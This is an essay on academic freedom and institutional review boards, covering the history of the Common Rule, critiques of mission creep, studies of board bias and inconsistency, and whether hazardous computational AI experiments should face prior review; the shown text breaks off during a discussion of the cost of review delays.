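# Academic freedom and the prior review of hazardous AI experiments

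## What is prior review, and what does academic freedom protect?

Prior review is a requirement that someone other than the researcher approve research before it begins. In universities, it is most familiar from research on human beings. A psychologist who wants to test volunteers, or a physician who wants to compare two drugs, must first submit a plan to a committee for approval. In the United States this committee is called an institutional review board (IRB); many other countries call it a research ethics committee. Scholars have complained about these committees for decades, usually on grounds of academic freedom. Academic freedom is the freedom of scholars to choose their questions, methods and conclusions, subject to the standards of their discipline rather than to outside authority.

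This old dispute now extends to computer science. A researcher can now harm strangers without studying any human being, for instance by giving an AI agent (a program that plans and takes actions on its own) access to live computer systems that other people depend on. Ethics boards don't normally review such experiments. Whether a board should review them depends partly on what existing boards do and on what academic freedom protects.

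### How an institutional review board works

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) has published reports on IRBs since 1981. Its 2013 report, *Regulation of Research on Human Subjects*, traces the IRB system to medical scandals. In the Tuskegee study, which began in Alabama in the early 1930s, government researchers followed the course of untreated syphilis in Black men, misled them about the study's purpose, and withheld penicillin after it became generally available. In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into poor, elderly patients without their consent.

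IRBs now get their duties from the Common Rule, a federal regulation so called because many departments and agencies share it (eighteen in 2013). The *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), published by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), requires a board to have at least five members. At least one must work mainly in science, at least one must work mainly outside it, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution. Members may not review projects in which they have a conflicting interest. The board may invite a specialist to help with a proposal beyond its members' competence, but the specialist has no vote.

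In full review, the board meets and decides by majority vote. It can approve the plan, refuse it, or require changes before approving it. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. Boards rarely refuse a plan outright and much more often require changes. A study for the National Institutes of Health, which AAUP staff cited in 2001 in *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research*, found that boards rejected few proposals but approved fewer than 20 percent as submitted.

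To approve a study, the board must find that the plan minimizes risks to subjects and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits and the importance of the expected knowledge. It also checks that the selection of subjects is equitable and that the researcher will ask for informed consent. Under the same criteria, the board should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

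How much scrutiny a study gets depends largely on whether it poses more than "minimal risk". Risk is minimal when the harm or discomfort the researcher anticipates is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. This definition is loose, since some people's daily lives are much more dangerous than others'. The AAUP subcommittee of 2013 doubted that anyone could write a better one and preferred to explain the term with examples, such as drawing blood, testing memory and checking eyesight. For certain listed kinds of minimal-risk study, the chair or one experienced member of the review board can do the review alone. This "expedited" reviewer can approve a study, but only the full board can refuse one.

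"Exempt" research is human-subjects research that the Common Rule frees from ordinary IRB approval. The eight exempt categories include surveys and interviews in which respondents can't be identified or wouldn't be harmed if their answers were disclosed, and brief, harmless experiments on consenting adults, such as having them play an online game. But in 1995 HHS recommended that investigators not decide for themselves whether their work is exempt, and most universities have someone else confirm it. The AAUP has asked HHS to withdraw that recommendation and let researchers decide.

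### From grant condition to campus rule

The requirement to ask permission before doing research began as a condition of federal funding. The legal scholar Hamburger (2004) recounts in *The New Censorship* that in 1966 the Surgeon General extended prior review to all Public Health Service grants for research involving human beings. Regulations followed in the 1970s. A university that wanted federal money for such research had to give the government a written assurance about how it would protect subjects.

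Before the 2018 revision, a university had to promise in its assurance that all nonexempt human-subjects research on its campus would meet the ethical standards behind the IRB system, whoever funded it. Universities could design another procedure for research without federal money, but most sent everything to the IRB. The AAUP attributes this to fear of lawsuits from subjects and to the amount of federal grant money at stake. According to the AAUP staff report, roughly 75 percent of the largest research institutions had extended IRB review to all human-subjects research by about 2000. The University of Minnesota's policy explicitly named surveys and applied to research "irrespective of its funding source".

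Under the narrower current text, HHS asks for an assurance only about covered research that a federal agency conducts or supports, and nobody may start a nonexempt study of that kind until the university has certified that its IRB approved it. So if a sociologist with no grant must still wait for the board, the reason is usually the university's own policy. Critics call this spread of review beyond its original purpose "mission creep." The federal requirements may shrink further. HHS has said it is considering revising the Common Rule to expand the exemptions, and APLU's *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026), from an association of public universities, lists a rule on exemptions and IRB oversight at the proposed-rule stage.

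### Four points at which others can control research

An IRB uses its main power at the start of a study. Others can also control research when a scholar seeks funding, does the work, or tries to publish.

A refusal has a different effect at each point. A funder that turns down a proposal leaves the scholar free to find another funder or do the work with less money. A board that forbids a study prevents it from starting at that institution, and nobody learns whether the board's worry was justified. Control of conduct leaves the scholar free to begin but limits how the work is done, as laboratory safety rules do. An IRB has some of this power too, because it must re-examine riskier studies at least once a year. Control of publication comes after any harm from the experiment itself, so it can only stop the findings from spreading. The historical model for this kind of control is seventeenth-century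 England, where printers needed a licensor's permission for every book.

The AAUP staff report of 2001 blurs the line between funding research and permitting it to start. AAUP staff described the peer review of grants as "a form of 'prior review'" to which nobody objects, and inferred that the government may likewise ask for an assurance about risk before it pays. Hamburger answered that deciding how to spend the government's own money is very different from setting up a system of permissions for students and faculty across the country. His argument is stronger wherever the board's authority extends to unfunded work. The AAUP's comparison holds up reasonably well when the government finances the study and the condition applies only to that study.

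Notification is a weaker duty than prior review. The researcher tells an office about the planned work and then goes ahead, and the office cannot veto it. If the researcher has to wait for a reply, notification no longer differs from prior review. This can easily happen with exempt studies, which formally need no approval but may not begin until someone confirms that they are exempt.

After-the-fact accountability lets researchers proceed without permission, but they can face lawsuits, misconduct proceedings or criminal charges once harm or wrongdoing has occurred. The AAUP subcommittee relied on it when it proposed letting researchers classify their own studies, since a university could bring misconduct charges against anyone who knew, or ought to have known, that a study posed more than minimal risk. Only deterrence then protects the first people a bad judgment would harm, which is probably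 enough when the study is an embarrassing questionnaire.

### Two accounts of academic freedom

The classic American statement of academic freedom is the AAUP's *1915 Declaration of Principles on Academic Freedom and Academic Tenure*. It argues that the public supports scholars so that it can learn what trained people find when they investigate a question, and that their findings lose their value if anyone can suspect that trustees, donors or politicians shaped them. It concludes that professors should be as independent of the trustees in their conclusions as federal judges are of the president who appoints them.

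The standards of scholarship limit this independence. The freedom covers conclusions "gained by a scholar's method and held in a scholar's spirit", and only fellow scholars may decide when someone has departed from that method. The committee claimed absolute freedom for the academic profession as a body, but expressly declined to claim it for the individual professor's every utterance. It said little about research, setting the subject aside at the outset because freedom of inquiry seemed safe almost everywhere. It later called "complete and unlimited" freedom of inquiry the first condition of progress, but did not consider whether a scholar might need permission to begin an experiment.

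In *For the Common Good* (2009), the law professors Matthew Finkin and Robert Post defend a modern version of this professional account. They argue that academic freedom is the freedom to practise the profession by its own standards, not an additional right to free speech. Universities appoint and promote people by judging the quality of their ideas. A government may not judge its citizens' speech this way, but a right that forbade universities to do so would end scholarship.

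The rival account starts from the rights people have as citizens. Hamburger's argument concerns the US First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. He treats IRB approval as a form of licensing, which forbids an activity unless someone first obtains permission. He points out that a professor needs a board's consent merely to ask people about their political opinions. Hamburger quotes Jack Katz, an ethnographer, who complained that IRBs demand prior approval for inquiries that any US resident has the right to make. A right of this kind does not depend on scholarly competence.

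The accounts lead to different conclusions about a duty to ask permission. On the professional account, such a duty is not wrong in itself, and much depends on who decides and by what standard. The AAUP staff reasoned this way in 2001. They argued that scholars have a professional obligation not to harm their subjects, so a university may check that they meet it, but that a board would violate academic freedom if it banned research because it found the topic offensive (the report's examples are abortion, and race and intelligence). The membership of the boards is harder to square with this account, because the Common Rule requires a nonscientist and someone from outside the institution, while the 1915 committee held that people outside the profession cannot judge scholarly method. But the committee let lay trustees judge charges of "grave moral delinquency", so it never reserved every question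 about a professor for other professors. Whether an experiment endangers bystanders is hardly a question of scholarly merit, and a safety veto seems compatible with the 1915 principles if the people who hold it are competent, even if some of them are not academics. Yet Finkin, who supports the professional account, wrote a paper opposing IRBs as prior restraints, that is, as measures that block speech before it occurs, according to Hamburger.

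On the individual account, having to ask permission is itself an injury, however wise the board, and harm should instead be penalized afterwards. This protection is strong but applies to fewer activities. It covers speech and the press, and Hamburger accepts that governments routinely license conduct and products, including drugs. It therefore offers little to a scholar whose experiment counts as conduct.

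The AAUP has drawn on both accounts. Its 2013 subcommittee observed that nobody needs clearance from a "Moral Review Board" to ask a neighbour about voting, and concluded that research that consists only of free conversation or correspondence with autonomous adults should be exempt from review even if it carries some risk. This applies the citizen's argument to scholars. The 1915 Declaration contains a trace of the same argument, since the committee also defended what professors do and say outside the university. Wilson (2016), in *AAUP's 1915 Declaration of Principles*, calls this defence a radical advance. It is hard to derive from disciplinary standards alone, because a chemist's opinions on a strike, for example, fall outside the discipline of chemistry.

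Some legal texts outside the United States protect research by name. Article 5(3) of Germany's Basic Law, the constitution of 1949, declares that art and scholarship, research and teaching are free, so a German scientist does not need to show that an experiment is a form of speech. The article does not give parliament a general power to restrict research by ordinary law, and German courts accept limits only to protect other constitutional values, such as life and bodily integrity. Germany still has prior review, but on a small scale. The AAUP noted in 2013 that Germany and the Netherlands required ethics review only for clinical medical trials and exempted all other research on human subjects.

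Article 15(3) of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, commits states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research and creative activity". The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it. Which freedoms are "indispensable" is open to argument, and Article 4 allows limits set by law to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. Neither the German nor the international text rules out requiring researchers to ask permission, but both require the state to justify doing so. Protecting bystanders is a far better justification than disliking the topic.

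### Experiments that endanger people outside the study

A hazardous computational experiment is a study run on computers that could seriously harm people outside the research team, either while it runs or through what it produces. An AI agent with real network access might break into a company's machines during a test. A project on self-copying software might leave behind a program that spreads. The people harmed are typically neither researchers nor research subjects and have not consented to the risk.

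Most computing research falls well outside this definition. Training an image classifier on a public dataset doesn't endanger anyone in this way, nor does running a weak agent in an isolated simulation. An experiment's topic is a poor guide to whether it is hazardous. A study of how AI systems deceive people may be safe, while a routine test of automated software repair could be hazardous if the program can alter a hospital's live records.

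The Common Rule usually does not cover these experiments, because it protects living individuals about whom an investigator gathers information, not the owner of a computer that an agent damages. Some computational studies do have human subjects, such as volunteers who talk to a persuasive chatbot. An IRB may then review the study, but its approval criteria concern the risks to those volunteers. IRBs must also have procedures for reporting unanticipated problems "involving risks to subjects or others". These reports can cover harm to bystanders, but they reach the board only after the experiment has begun.

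## Why do critics say human-subjects review outgrew its purpose?

Most critics of IRBs accept that risky medical experiments need an outside check. They object that boards created to stop doctors from abusing patients came to decide whether a historian could record an interview. Boards began reviewing more kinds of research and treating more kinds of discomfort as harm. Federal rules explain only part of this spread, because universities and their boards often went further than the government required.

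### From the 1966 policy to the revised Common Rule

The Public Health Service adopted its 1966 policy because of dangers in medical research, but the review system covered social science almost from the start. Officials knew that it suited social science poorly. The 2001 AAUP staff report quotes the Surgeon General as saying in 1966 that a large range of social and behavioral research involved no personal risk to its subjects.

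In 1981 the government revised its regulations and added the first list of exemptions. According to the AAUP subcommittee of 2013, relatively few scholars complained about academic freedom in the years that followed. That changed after 1995, when HHS recommended that investigators not decide their own exemptions. The subcommittee objected that HHS had offered no official finding of fact, such as a report showing that researchers were judging risks badly. It traced the recommendation to public anger over newspaper reports in 1993 that the government had sponsored radiation experiments on people during and shortly after the Second World War. Those experiments were a good reason to watch medical researchers more closely, but they gave little reason to think that sociologists were misclassifying questionnaires. For this episode the subcommittee relied on *Ethical Imperialism* (2010), a history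 of IRBs and the social sciences by Zachary Schrag. Schrag also sat on the subcommittee, so the two accounts aren't independent.

Like HHS, the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programs for Congress, was reluctant to take researchers' word, and in 1996 it questioned how far the system relied on their assurances that they were following the rules. But checking those assurances was burdensome. To confirm an exemption, the University of Nevada, Reno, asked for the consent form, the questionnaire or test, and letters of permission from the research sites. The AAUP staff noted that such a file could be as bulky as one for a study that wasn't exempt. In a 1998 study for the National Institutes of Health, board chairs reported that only about a third of the studies eligible for exemption received it. HHS conceded in 2011 that the practice "appears to slow research without adding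 significant protection to subjects."

Oral historians spent two decades trying to get out of the system. In 1998 three historical associations persuaded the government to let boards review oral history under the expedited procedure. This made approval quicker but confirmed that historians needed it. Boards continued to treat oral history like medical research. A historian told a federal commission in 2000 that boards had asked her colleagues to submit detailed questionnaires before any interview, keep their narrators anonymous, and destroy the tapes afterwards or keep them private. Anonymity may protect a patient, but it makes an oral history much less useful to historians. In 2003 the American Historical Association thought it had reached an agreement with the federal office that oversees IRBs. Townsend (2006), writing for the association, reported that its staff had since surveyed policies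 at 252 colleges and universities and found them largely unchanged.

The revised Common Rule, in force since 2019, finally excluded this work from its definition of research. The exclusion covers scholarly and journalistic activities that focus directly on the specific individuals they gather information about, such as oral history, journalism, biography and historical scholarship. The rule also excludes certain public-health surveillance, criminal-justice and national-security activities. The exclusion for scholarship and journalism depends more on the purpose of an interview than on its risk. A historian may record a retired miner's life story without review, but a sociologist who asks the same miner the same questions in order to generalize about miners is still doing research under the rule, although the study may well be exempt.

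### What the critics object to

The Illinois White Paper of 2005, *Improving the System for Protecting Human Subjects*, by a University of Illinois group led by C. K. Gunsalus, did much to popularize the phrase "mission creep." The White Paper mainly argued that review had stopped working well. Boards had taken on more studies than they could handle, and they focused on procedures and documentation while neglecting difficult ethical questions. On this view, narrowing review would protect subjects better, because boards that spent less time on the wording of surveys would have more time for dangerous drug trials.

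The AAUP has made this point too, but it "is not interested in efficiency so much as freedom," Schrag said in Relias Media's *Give investigators more authority to approve some protocols*. The association was slow to reach its present position. Schrag (2012), in *New AAUP Report on IRB Rules*, recalls that a subcommittee warned in 1981 that "the IRB mechanism can be a serious threat to academic freedom." But the subcommittee accepted that the government could require prior review of research it paid for. The AAUP staff took their 2001 funding argument from the subcommittee's report.

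The staff went further in 2001 and also defended review of unfunded research, arguing that a scholar's duty not to harm subjects doesn't depend on who funds the research. They thought the problem was how boards applied the rules. Boards were judging social science by the standards of clinical medicine, often because they had few social scientists as members. The board at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, for instance, had thirty-six members, one of them a psychologist. The staff hoped that better membership and better communication would fix this.

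The AAUP's *Research on Human Subjects* (2006) criticized the rules themselves. It was written by a subcommittee under the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who had also chaired the 1981 subcommittee. The rules require board members to weigh a study's risks against the importance of the expected knowledge, so members can forbid a colleague's study simply because they consider its question unimportant. "There could hardly be a more obvious potential threat to academic freedom," the subcommittee wrote. The staff had seen the same danger in 2001 and had worried that scholars would choose cautious projects to avoid a board's displeasure. The subcommittee concluded that research on autonomous adults should be exempt from review outright if it consisted only of surveys, interviews or observation in public places.

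The 2006 report mentions the staff report only in an endnote and doesn't explain the change. One likely reason is that persuasion had failed, as the historians had found. The subcommittee remarked that years of published complaints had accomplished little beyond "an angry and deeply dismaying literature." Another likely reason is that the argument based on federal funding covered too few projects. At the University of Chicago, nearly 80 percent of the projects before the social science board had only personal or private funding, or none. The staff's second argument, based on the duty not to harm subjects, still applied to these projects, but it was weak where a study posed hardly any risk.

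In 2006 the AAUP took no stand on Hamburger's claim that the federal requirement was unconstitutional, but its 2013 subcommittee made its own free-speech objection to the review of interviews. The subcommittee also found the AAUP's earlier list of exempt methods too short, since it left out methods such as writing to biologists for their views on teaching evolution, or taking part in the life of the people an anthropologist is studying. Adding more methods would not have solved the problem, so the subcommittee looked for a principle for exemption and settled mainly on minimal risk.

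None of these reports opposed review of dangerous research. In 2006 the AAUP rejected proposals to exempt all of social science, partly because of Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. Milgram ordered volunteers to do things they falsely believed would hurt another person, and such an experience might cause serious psychological harm. The subcommittee added that some biomedical research is harmless, so it preferred to sort studies by method instead of discipline. In 2013 its successor called a return to a time without any regulation "out of the question". The AAUP's case against reviewing harmless interviews therefore gives little support to anyone who wants to run a seriously dangerous computer experiment without approval.

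Schrag's book makes the different, historical charge that federal officials wrote their rules with medical experiments in mind and imposed them on social scientists without first investigating what harm social scientists did. If this is right, "mission creep" is a slightly misleading name, because the rules covered social science from early on, though no one had made a case for including it. The 2013 subcommittee likewise complained that the government had relied chiefly on information from medical researchers. Milgram's work gave officials some reason for concern, but it is a poor reason to review every survey.

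Rasmussen (2009) responded to the AAUP's 2006 report in *Problems with Minimal-Risk Research Oversight*, an article in a journal of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. She argues that the report didn't demonstrate any threat to academic freedom, and that streamlining IRB review for certain kinds of research would better address the practical problems. The AAUP's report partly supports her, since it called the threat "potential" and illustrated it mainly with stories. Many of these stories are about delay and clumsiness, which a faster procedure could fix, but some are not. One board told a white doctoral student not to interview African American doctoral students about their career expectations, because the interview might traumatize them. A faster review would not have solved this problem, because the board would still have closed off a line of inquiry to protect adults who were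 free to decline.

Rasmussen also argues that review by academic departments might not protect subjects well enough and would pose its own threats to academic freedom. A scholar's departmental colleagues may be her rivals, or may despise her methods. The AAUP had suggested departmental approval only as one option for research without federal money, mainly for students, so this objection doesn't affect its central proposal. A mixed arrangement may avoid some of the danger. At the University of Maryland, according to the AAUP staff, the psychology department looked at proposals first, and the university's board gave considerable weight to its opinion that a study was exempt.

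The newest major critique appears in the Academic Freedom Alliance's *AFA Releases Guidance Statement on Institutional Review Boards* (2026). The alliance, a US association of faculty members, calls mission creep an "ongoing threat to academic freedom" and describes boards as "tribunals without significant accountability." It differs from the AAUP in being as concerned about delays to biomedical research as about the social sciences, and in accusing boards of supervising the intellectual content and political implications of research.

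*Science Is the Thing* (Morris, Jussim and colleagues, 2025) makes much of the case behind the statement. Morris chaired the committee that drafted the alliance's statement, and his three co-authors sat on it. They describe an era of "Hyper-Protectionism," in which boards try to eliminate all risk and shield the university from all criticism. For example, they say the IRB at Rutgers regularly orders social scientists without federal funding to stop collecting data, in case they enroll more participants than planned. A ceiling on enrollment makes sense in a drug trial, where each additional patient takes a physical risk, but much less sense for a harmless questionnaire. The paper's historical argument is less convincing. It praises Werner Forssmann, who in 1929 threaded a catheter through a vein in his arm into his own heart and later won a Nobel Prize. A few unreviewed experiments that turned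 out well can't show how often such experiments turn out badly, and Forssmann was risking only himself.

The charge of political interference needs stronger evidence than the alliance's supporters have given. Honeycutt and Weiss write in *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed* that faculty members filed ethics complaints against researchers at their own organization, the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, while those researchers were still collecting data. Their account shows that opponents of a study will try to use a board against it, but not that boards cooperate. Experiments on reviewers' decisions address that question more directly.

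### How review went wrong in two studies

In 2006 the AAUP described one of the best-documented complaints, which concerned an observational study of substance abuse treatment. The researchers worked at several sites and needed approval from nine boards, which took nearly eighteen months and 17 percent of the total research budget. The boards asked for many changes to the format and wording of consent and survey forms, and whenever one board demanded a change, all the others had to approve it. The researchers said that, by the end, the study hadn't substantially changed and its subjects were no better protected. That is their own assessment, but the time and money spent are much firmer evidence than a general complaint about bureaucracy. The revised Common Rule now generally requires a single board for federally supported studies at several US institutions, which should prevent much of this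 repetition.

The second case comes from the AAUP staff report. A scholar wanted to interview *curanderos*, traditional healers who advise and treat people in Hispanic communities. The IRB told her to obtain signed consent forms. Some of the healers were in the country illegally, some could have faced charges of practising medicine without a license, and most could not read. A signed form would have created a record that could endanger them, so she refused. After months of negotiation, administrators agreed that each healer could begin the recorded interview with a blessing on the research instead of giving a name. By then she had lost much of her money for transcription and translation.

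The board in this second case did not have to insist, because the Common Rule allows a board to waive written consent when the form would be the only record linking the subject to the study and the main risk is a breach of confidentiality. A board with an anthropologist on it might have known this. The case therefore fits the staff's 2001 diagnosis, that boards misapplied workable rules, better than the later view that the rules themselves were the problem.

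Nobody knows how typical such cases are. In 2006 the AAUP found hardly any empirical research on the system's burdens and none on its benefits, and in 2013 it still knew of no comprehensive study. It acknowledged that many researchers had thanked their boards for help with moral questions, and that many board members believed they had improved studies and protected subjects. In December 2011 a presidential commission on bioethics said the system provided substantial protection, but noted in the same report a "dearth of knowledge" about whether the protections worked.

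### Why boards kept taking on more

The Common Rule itself encourages expansion. It covers all human-subjects research except what it lists as exempt. The 2013 subcommittee observed that governments normally list what they forbid instead, and leave everything else free. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge," but does not define that phrase, so each board has to interpret it. Under the older version of the rule, journalists at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill agreed with their board that most news stories fell outside the definition, but that a story using an opinion poll would need review.

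Naming the research that needs approval, instead of the research that doesn't, would change less than one might expect. The American Anthropological Association had proposed this reversal, and the 2013 subcommittee revised the proposal to say that research on autonomous adults needs approval only if it poses more than a minimal risk of physical or psychological harm. The subcommittee then noticed that this was logically equivalent to its earlier recommendation to exempt research that poses no more than minimal risk. When a single principle divides all research in two, a rule can describe either half with the same result. The default matters when the rule relies on a list of examples, since no list is complete, and in doubtful cases, where someone has to decide which side a study falls on.

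Fear of lawsuits also pushes universities to review studies that aren't federally funded. The AAUP staff explained how a lawyer would see the risk. If a university reviews only federally funded studies, a subject who claims an injury in a privately funded one will argue that the university acted unreasonably by choosing not to use a safety procedure it already had. If the board had approved the study, the university could cite the approval in its defence. Administrators would also have found it awkward to say publicly that they protected some subjects less because of who funded the study. In 2006 the AAUP suspected that the fear of lawsuits was exaggerated, but admitted it had no hard evidence.

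Money and federal pressure also matter. The White Paper blamed the expansion of review on universities' exaggerated precautions against a federal shutdown of their research. But federal pressure can't be the whole explanation. By 2006, 164 institutions, including Harvard, Princeton and Berkeley, had declined to promise that they would apply the federal regulations to research without federal funding. The AAUP's impression was that many of them still applied the regulations to that research, perhaps because they had no agreed alternative or their faculty didn't know one was possible. If they did, the narrower federal assurance in the current Common Rule may not change universities' habits much either.

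Individual board members also have reason to be cautious. They will face questions if they approve a study that injures someone, but if they delay a harmless one, only the researcher is likely to complain. The AAUP staff noted that a member who refuses to treat a study as exempt runs little risk of blame. After a patient died in a gene-transfer study at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999, critics called for stronger protections, but there is no such outcry over studies that never take place. In an informal survey in 2000, which drew responses from about two hundred professors, some reported that students had turned away from research that would need review, and a few said they had encouraged students to do so.

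Some of this caution is reasonable. A board should be willing to delay several harmless studies to catch one that could kill someone. This argument weakens as the worst plausible outcome becomes milder, and boards haven't always adjusted. The American Educational Research Association complained that officials had encouraged boards to treat boredom, worry, frustration and annoyance as psychological harms. The 2013 subcommittee replied that a bored or embarrassed person hasn't suffered an injury, and that boards should reserve the word "harm" for things like psychotic episodes, mental impairment and mental illness.

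A researcher who thinks a board has overreached usually has nowhere to appeal. In 1981 the government said that universities could set up an appeals process, but that only another IRB could approve a study an IRB had rejected. The 2006 subcommittee knew of no university with a formal appeals process, and it blamed this "unchecked power" for many of the worst cases. By 2013 the AAUP could describe one, at Virginia Commonwealth University, where a successful appeal only sends the study to a different board. The federal restriction has a sensible purpose, since without it an administrator eager for grant money could overrule a finding that a trial was too dangerous. But a university could still let a separate body check whether the board considered the evidence and applied the right standards, and return the study to the board if it hadn't.

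## Do ethics boards judge risk, or ideas?

Stories about meddling boards show that a board can object to a study's ideas instead of its risks, but not how often this happens, because scholars who had no trouble with a board rarely write about it. An experiment can provide better evidence by giving reviewers proposals with the same treatment of subjects but different research questions.

### Do politically sensitive proposals fare worse?

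Ceci, Peters and Plotkin reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Human Subjects Review, Personal Values, and the Regulation of Social Science Research* (1985). They had 157 university boards review invented proposals for studies of discrimination in hiring. In the politically sensitive versions, the researcher wanted to document discrimination against women or racial minorities, or "reverse discrimination" against white men. In the others, the possible victims were short or obese people, a subject that aroused little political feeling at the time. Ceci and his colleagues varied the ethical problems separately, so that only some versions involved deceiving the subjects or failing to tell them the truth afterwards.

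Boards were about twice as likely to reject the sensitive proposals. Decisions on nonsensitive proposals depended mainly on whether the proposal had ethical problems, but such problems did little to predict decisions on sensitive ones. When boards refused sensitive proposals, they most often cited the political impact the findings might have. Many did so even though, under federal criteria, boards were already supposed to leave such long-range effects out of their assessment of risk.

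The reasons the boards gave don't support the defence that the topic affected the risk, for example because an employer exposed for racial discrimination may be more likely to be sued than one exposed for preferring tall applicants. A better objection is that the experiment shows only the first decision on a proposal. Real boards usually ask for changes, and some of the rejected studies might have gone ahead after negotiation. The experiment also used a single research topic and is more than forty years old. It doesn't settle the boards' motives either, since political opinions or fear of controversy could have produced these results.

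The most prominent recent evidence comes from Britain and is much weaker in design. In February 2024 the Conservative government commissioned Alice Sullivan, a sociologist at University College London, to examine barriers to research on sex and gender. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Excessive bureaucracy’ used to block ‘gender-critical’ research* (2025), her report drew on submissions from 130 academics. It concluded that ethics committees had "blocked or delayed" research by applying criteria beyond their proper remit, and that excessive bureaucracy gives activists a way to influence what universities do. ("Gender-critical" academics hold that biology determines sex and that sex is distinct from gender identity.)

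The submissions can't show how common such obstruction is. Times Higher Education's *Post-Cass, promoting accurate data should never be seen as partisan* describes the call for evidence as a request for people in the UK to report barriers they had experienced, with ethics committees named as one possible source. People with a grievance had the most reason to reply. Even if every account is accurate, nobody knows how many similar studies passed without trouble, or whether researchers with the opposite views had as much difficulty.

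The report's official standing is also disputed. In a written answer to Parliament, *Data, Statistics and Research on Sex and Gender Independent Review* (Griffith, 2025), a minister said that the government had published Sullivan's earlier report in March 2025 but that she had "self-published" the one on barriers. That doesn't affect whether the report is right, so objections to its method matter more. TransActual, a trans campaign group, accuses the review of asking leading questions in its *Statement on the Sullivan Review*, and points to Sullivan's role as an adviser to Sex Matters, a group on the other side of the dispute. The University of Glasgow's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations* (2026) reports researchers' warning that the review's own recommendations, including those on research ethics, could erode academic freedom.

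In this field it is also hard to tell an objection to risk from an objection to an idea. *Sex and Gender Identity* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Academic Ethics*, argues that respect for women in research requires collecting data on sex appropriately. A committee that tells a researcher to replace a question about sex with one about gender identity may believe the change spares participants distress, while the researcher believes it spoils the data. Ceci and his colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the treatment of subjects the same and changing only the hypothesis. Repeating their experiment with current topics, and with hypotheses that please and offend each political side, would reveal more about bias than collecting more testimony.

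Complaints to ethics committees are easier to document than bias within them. According to an opinion article in UnHerd (2025), an appendix to Sullivan's report describes an organization that opposed her review and complained about it to her university's ethics committee. The researchers at FIRE faced the same tactic. In both cases, the evidence shows how a project's opponents behave but little about how committees respond to them.

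### When bad proposals become rare

A board could also drift towards refusing harmless work without disliking anyone's ideas. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people widen a category when clear examples of it become scarce. In the first experiment, participants judged whether dots were blue, and they began to call some purple dots blue as blue dots became rarer.

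In the last of their seven experiments, 84 Harvard students acted as IRB reviewers. The researchers first wrote 381 short proposals and had 361 people recruited online rate, from 1 to 7, whether each study should be allowed. They then chose 273 proposals and sorted them by average rating. A typical ethical proposal was to ask participants to list cities they would like to visit. An ambiguous one was to give them a plant described as an itch remedy that would in fact make them itch. An unethical one was to ask them to lick frozen human feces.

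Each student approved or rejected 240 proposals, one at a time. For half the students, the share of unethical proposals stayed at a third. For the other half, it stayed at a third for the first 96 proposals, then fell in steps to about 4 percent. By the end, this second group was rejecting more of the ambiguous proposals than at the start, while the first group showed no such change. The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, since the estimated effect was about five times its standard error.

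These students weren't trained reviewers, and they worked alone. The proposals averaged 25 words, and the students' decisions affected no one. A real board has written criteria, a full protocol and members who may remember what it approved last year, all of which could help keep its standard steady. But Levari and colleagues found that the shift in judging dots persisted when they told participants to be consistent, and even when they paid them for it. They didn't try these remedies on the research proposals, so their results don't show whether telling a board to be consistent would work.

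Other research on rare targets has found the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that people searching images usually miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare, because they become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. A board that seldom sees a dangerous study might therefore become stricter about doubtful cases, or it might get used to approving everything and miss the dangerous one. The student experiment supports the first possibility, but it is weak evidence about professional boards. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists the 2018 paper among those that researchers are seeking to have replicated.

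### One protocol, many boards

If boards measured risk by a common standard, they would reach similar decisions about the same study. Medical research at several sites long provided a test of this, because each site's board had to review the same plan. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes how one such study, which only observed existing care, was reviewed at 43 primary care clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted it from review, ten gave it expedited review, 31 required full review, and one rejected it as too risky.

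Some of this disagreement might be tolerable if the stricter boards had made the study safer, but they mostly asked for edits. About three-quarters of the sites required at least one resubmission, but only 12 percent required any change of procedure or substance, and most of the other revisions concerned the wording of consent documents. Twelve sites asked for provisions that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. Green and colleagues estimated that staff spent about 4,680 hours on the approval process over 19 months. Because they had to do this work themselves, their judgment of which changes were pointless deserves some caution, but the spread of decisions from exemption to refusal doesn't depend on that judgment.

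Boards can also disagree when one of them approves something dangerous. In 2009 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) invented a medical device and sent a protocol for testing it to three independent boards, meaning boards unconnected to any research institution. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports that one of the three approved it. That board later closed. Three boards are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the test revealed a kind of failure that researchers' complaints never would, since researchers don't complain when a board approves too easily.

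Using one board for all the sites removes the disagreement and much of the waiting. In *Costs and Benefits of the National Cancer Institute Central Institutional Review Board*, Wagner, Murray and colleagues (2010) compared cancer research sites that used a central board with sites that used their own. Reviews at sites using the central board took about 34 fewer days on average and about six fewer hours of research staff time. Running the central board still cost about $55,000 a month more than it saved. Wagner and colleagues didn't compare the quality of the reviews, because no standard definition of quality existed. Quality is also an open question under the single-board rule now in force for most federally supported multi-site research. The rule ends the visible disagreement, but the one board may decide wrongly, and there is no second board to reveal the mistake.

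### What delay costs

Whitney and Schneider tried to count the cost of delay in deaths, in *A Method to Estimate the Cost in Lives of Ethics Board Review of Biomedical Research* (2011). The basic calculation is simple. Take a treatment that a trial has shown to save lives, estimate how many deaths it prevents each year, and multiply by the time that ethics review added before doctors learned the result:

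deaths from delay = deaths prevented per year × years of delay

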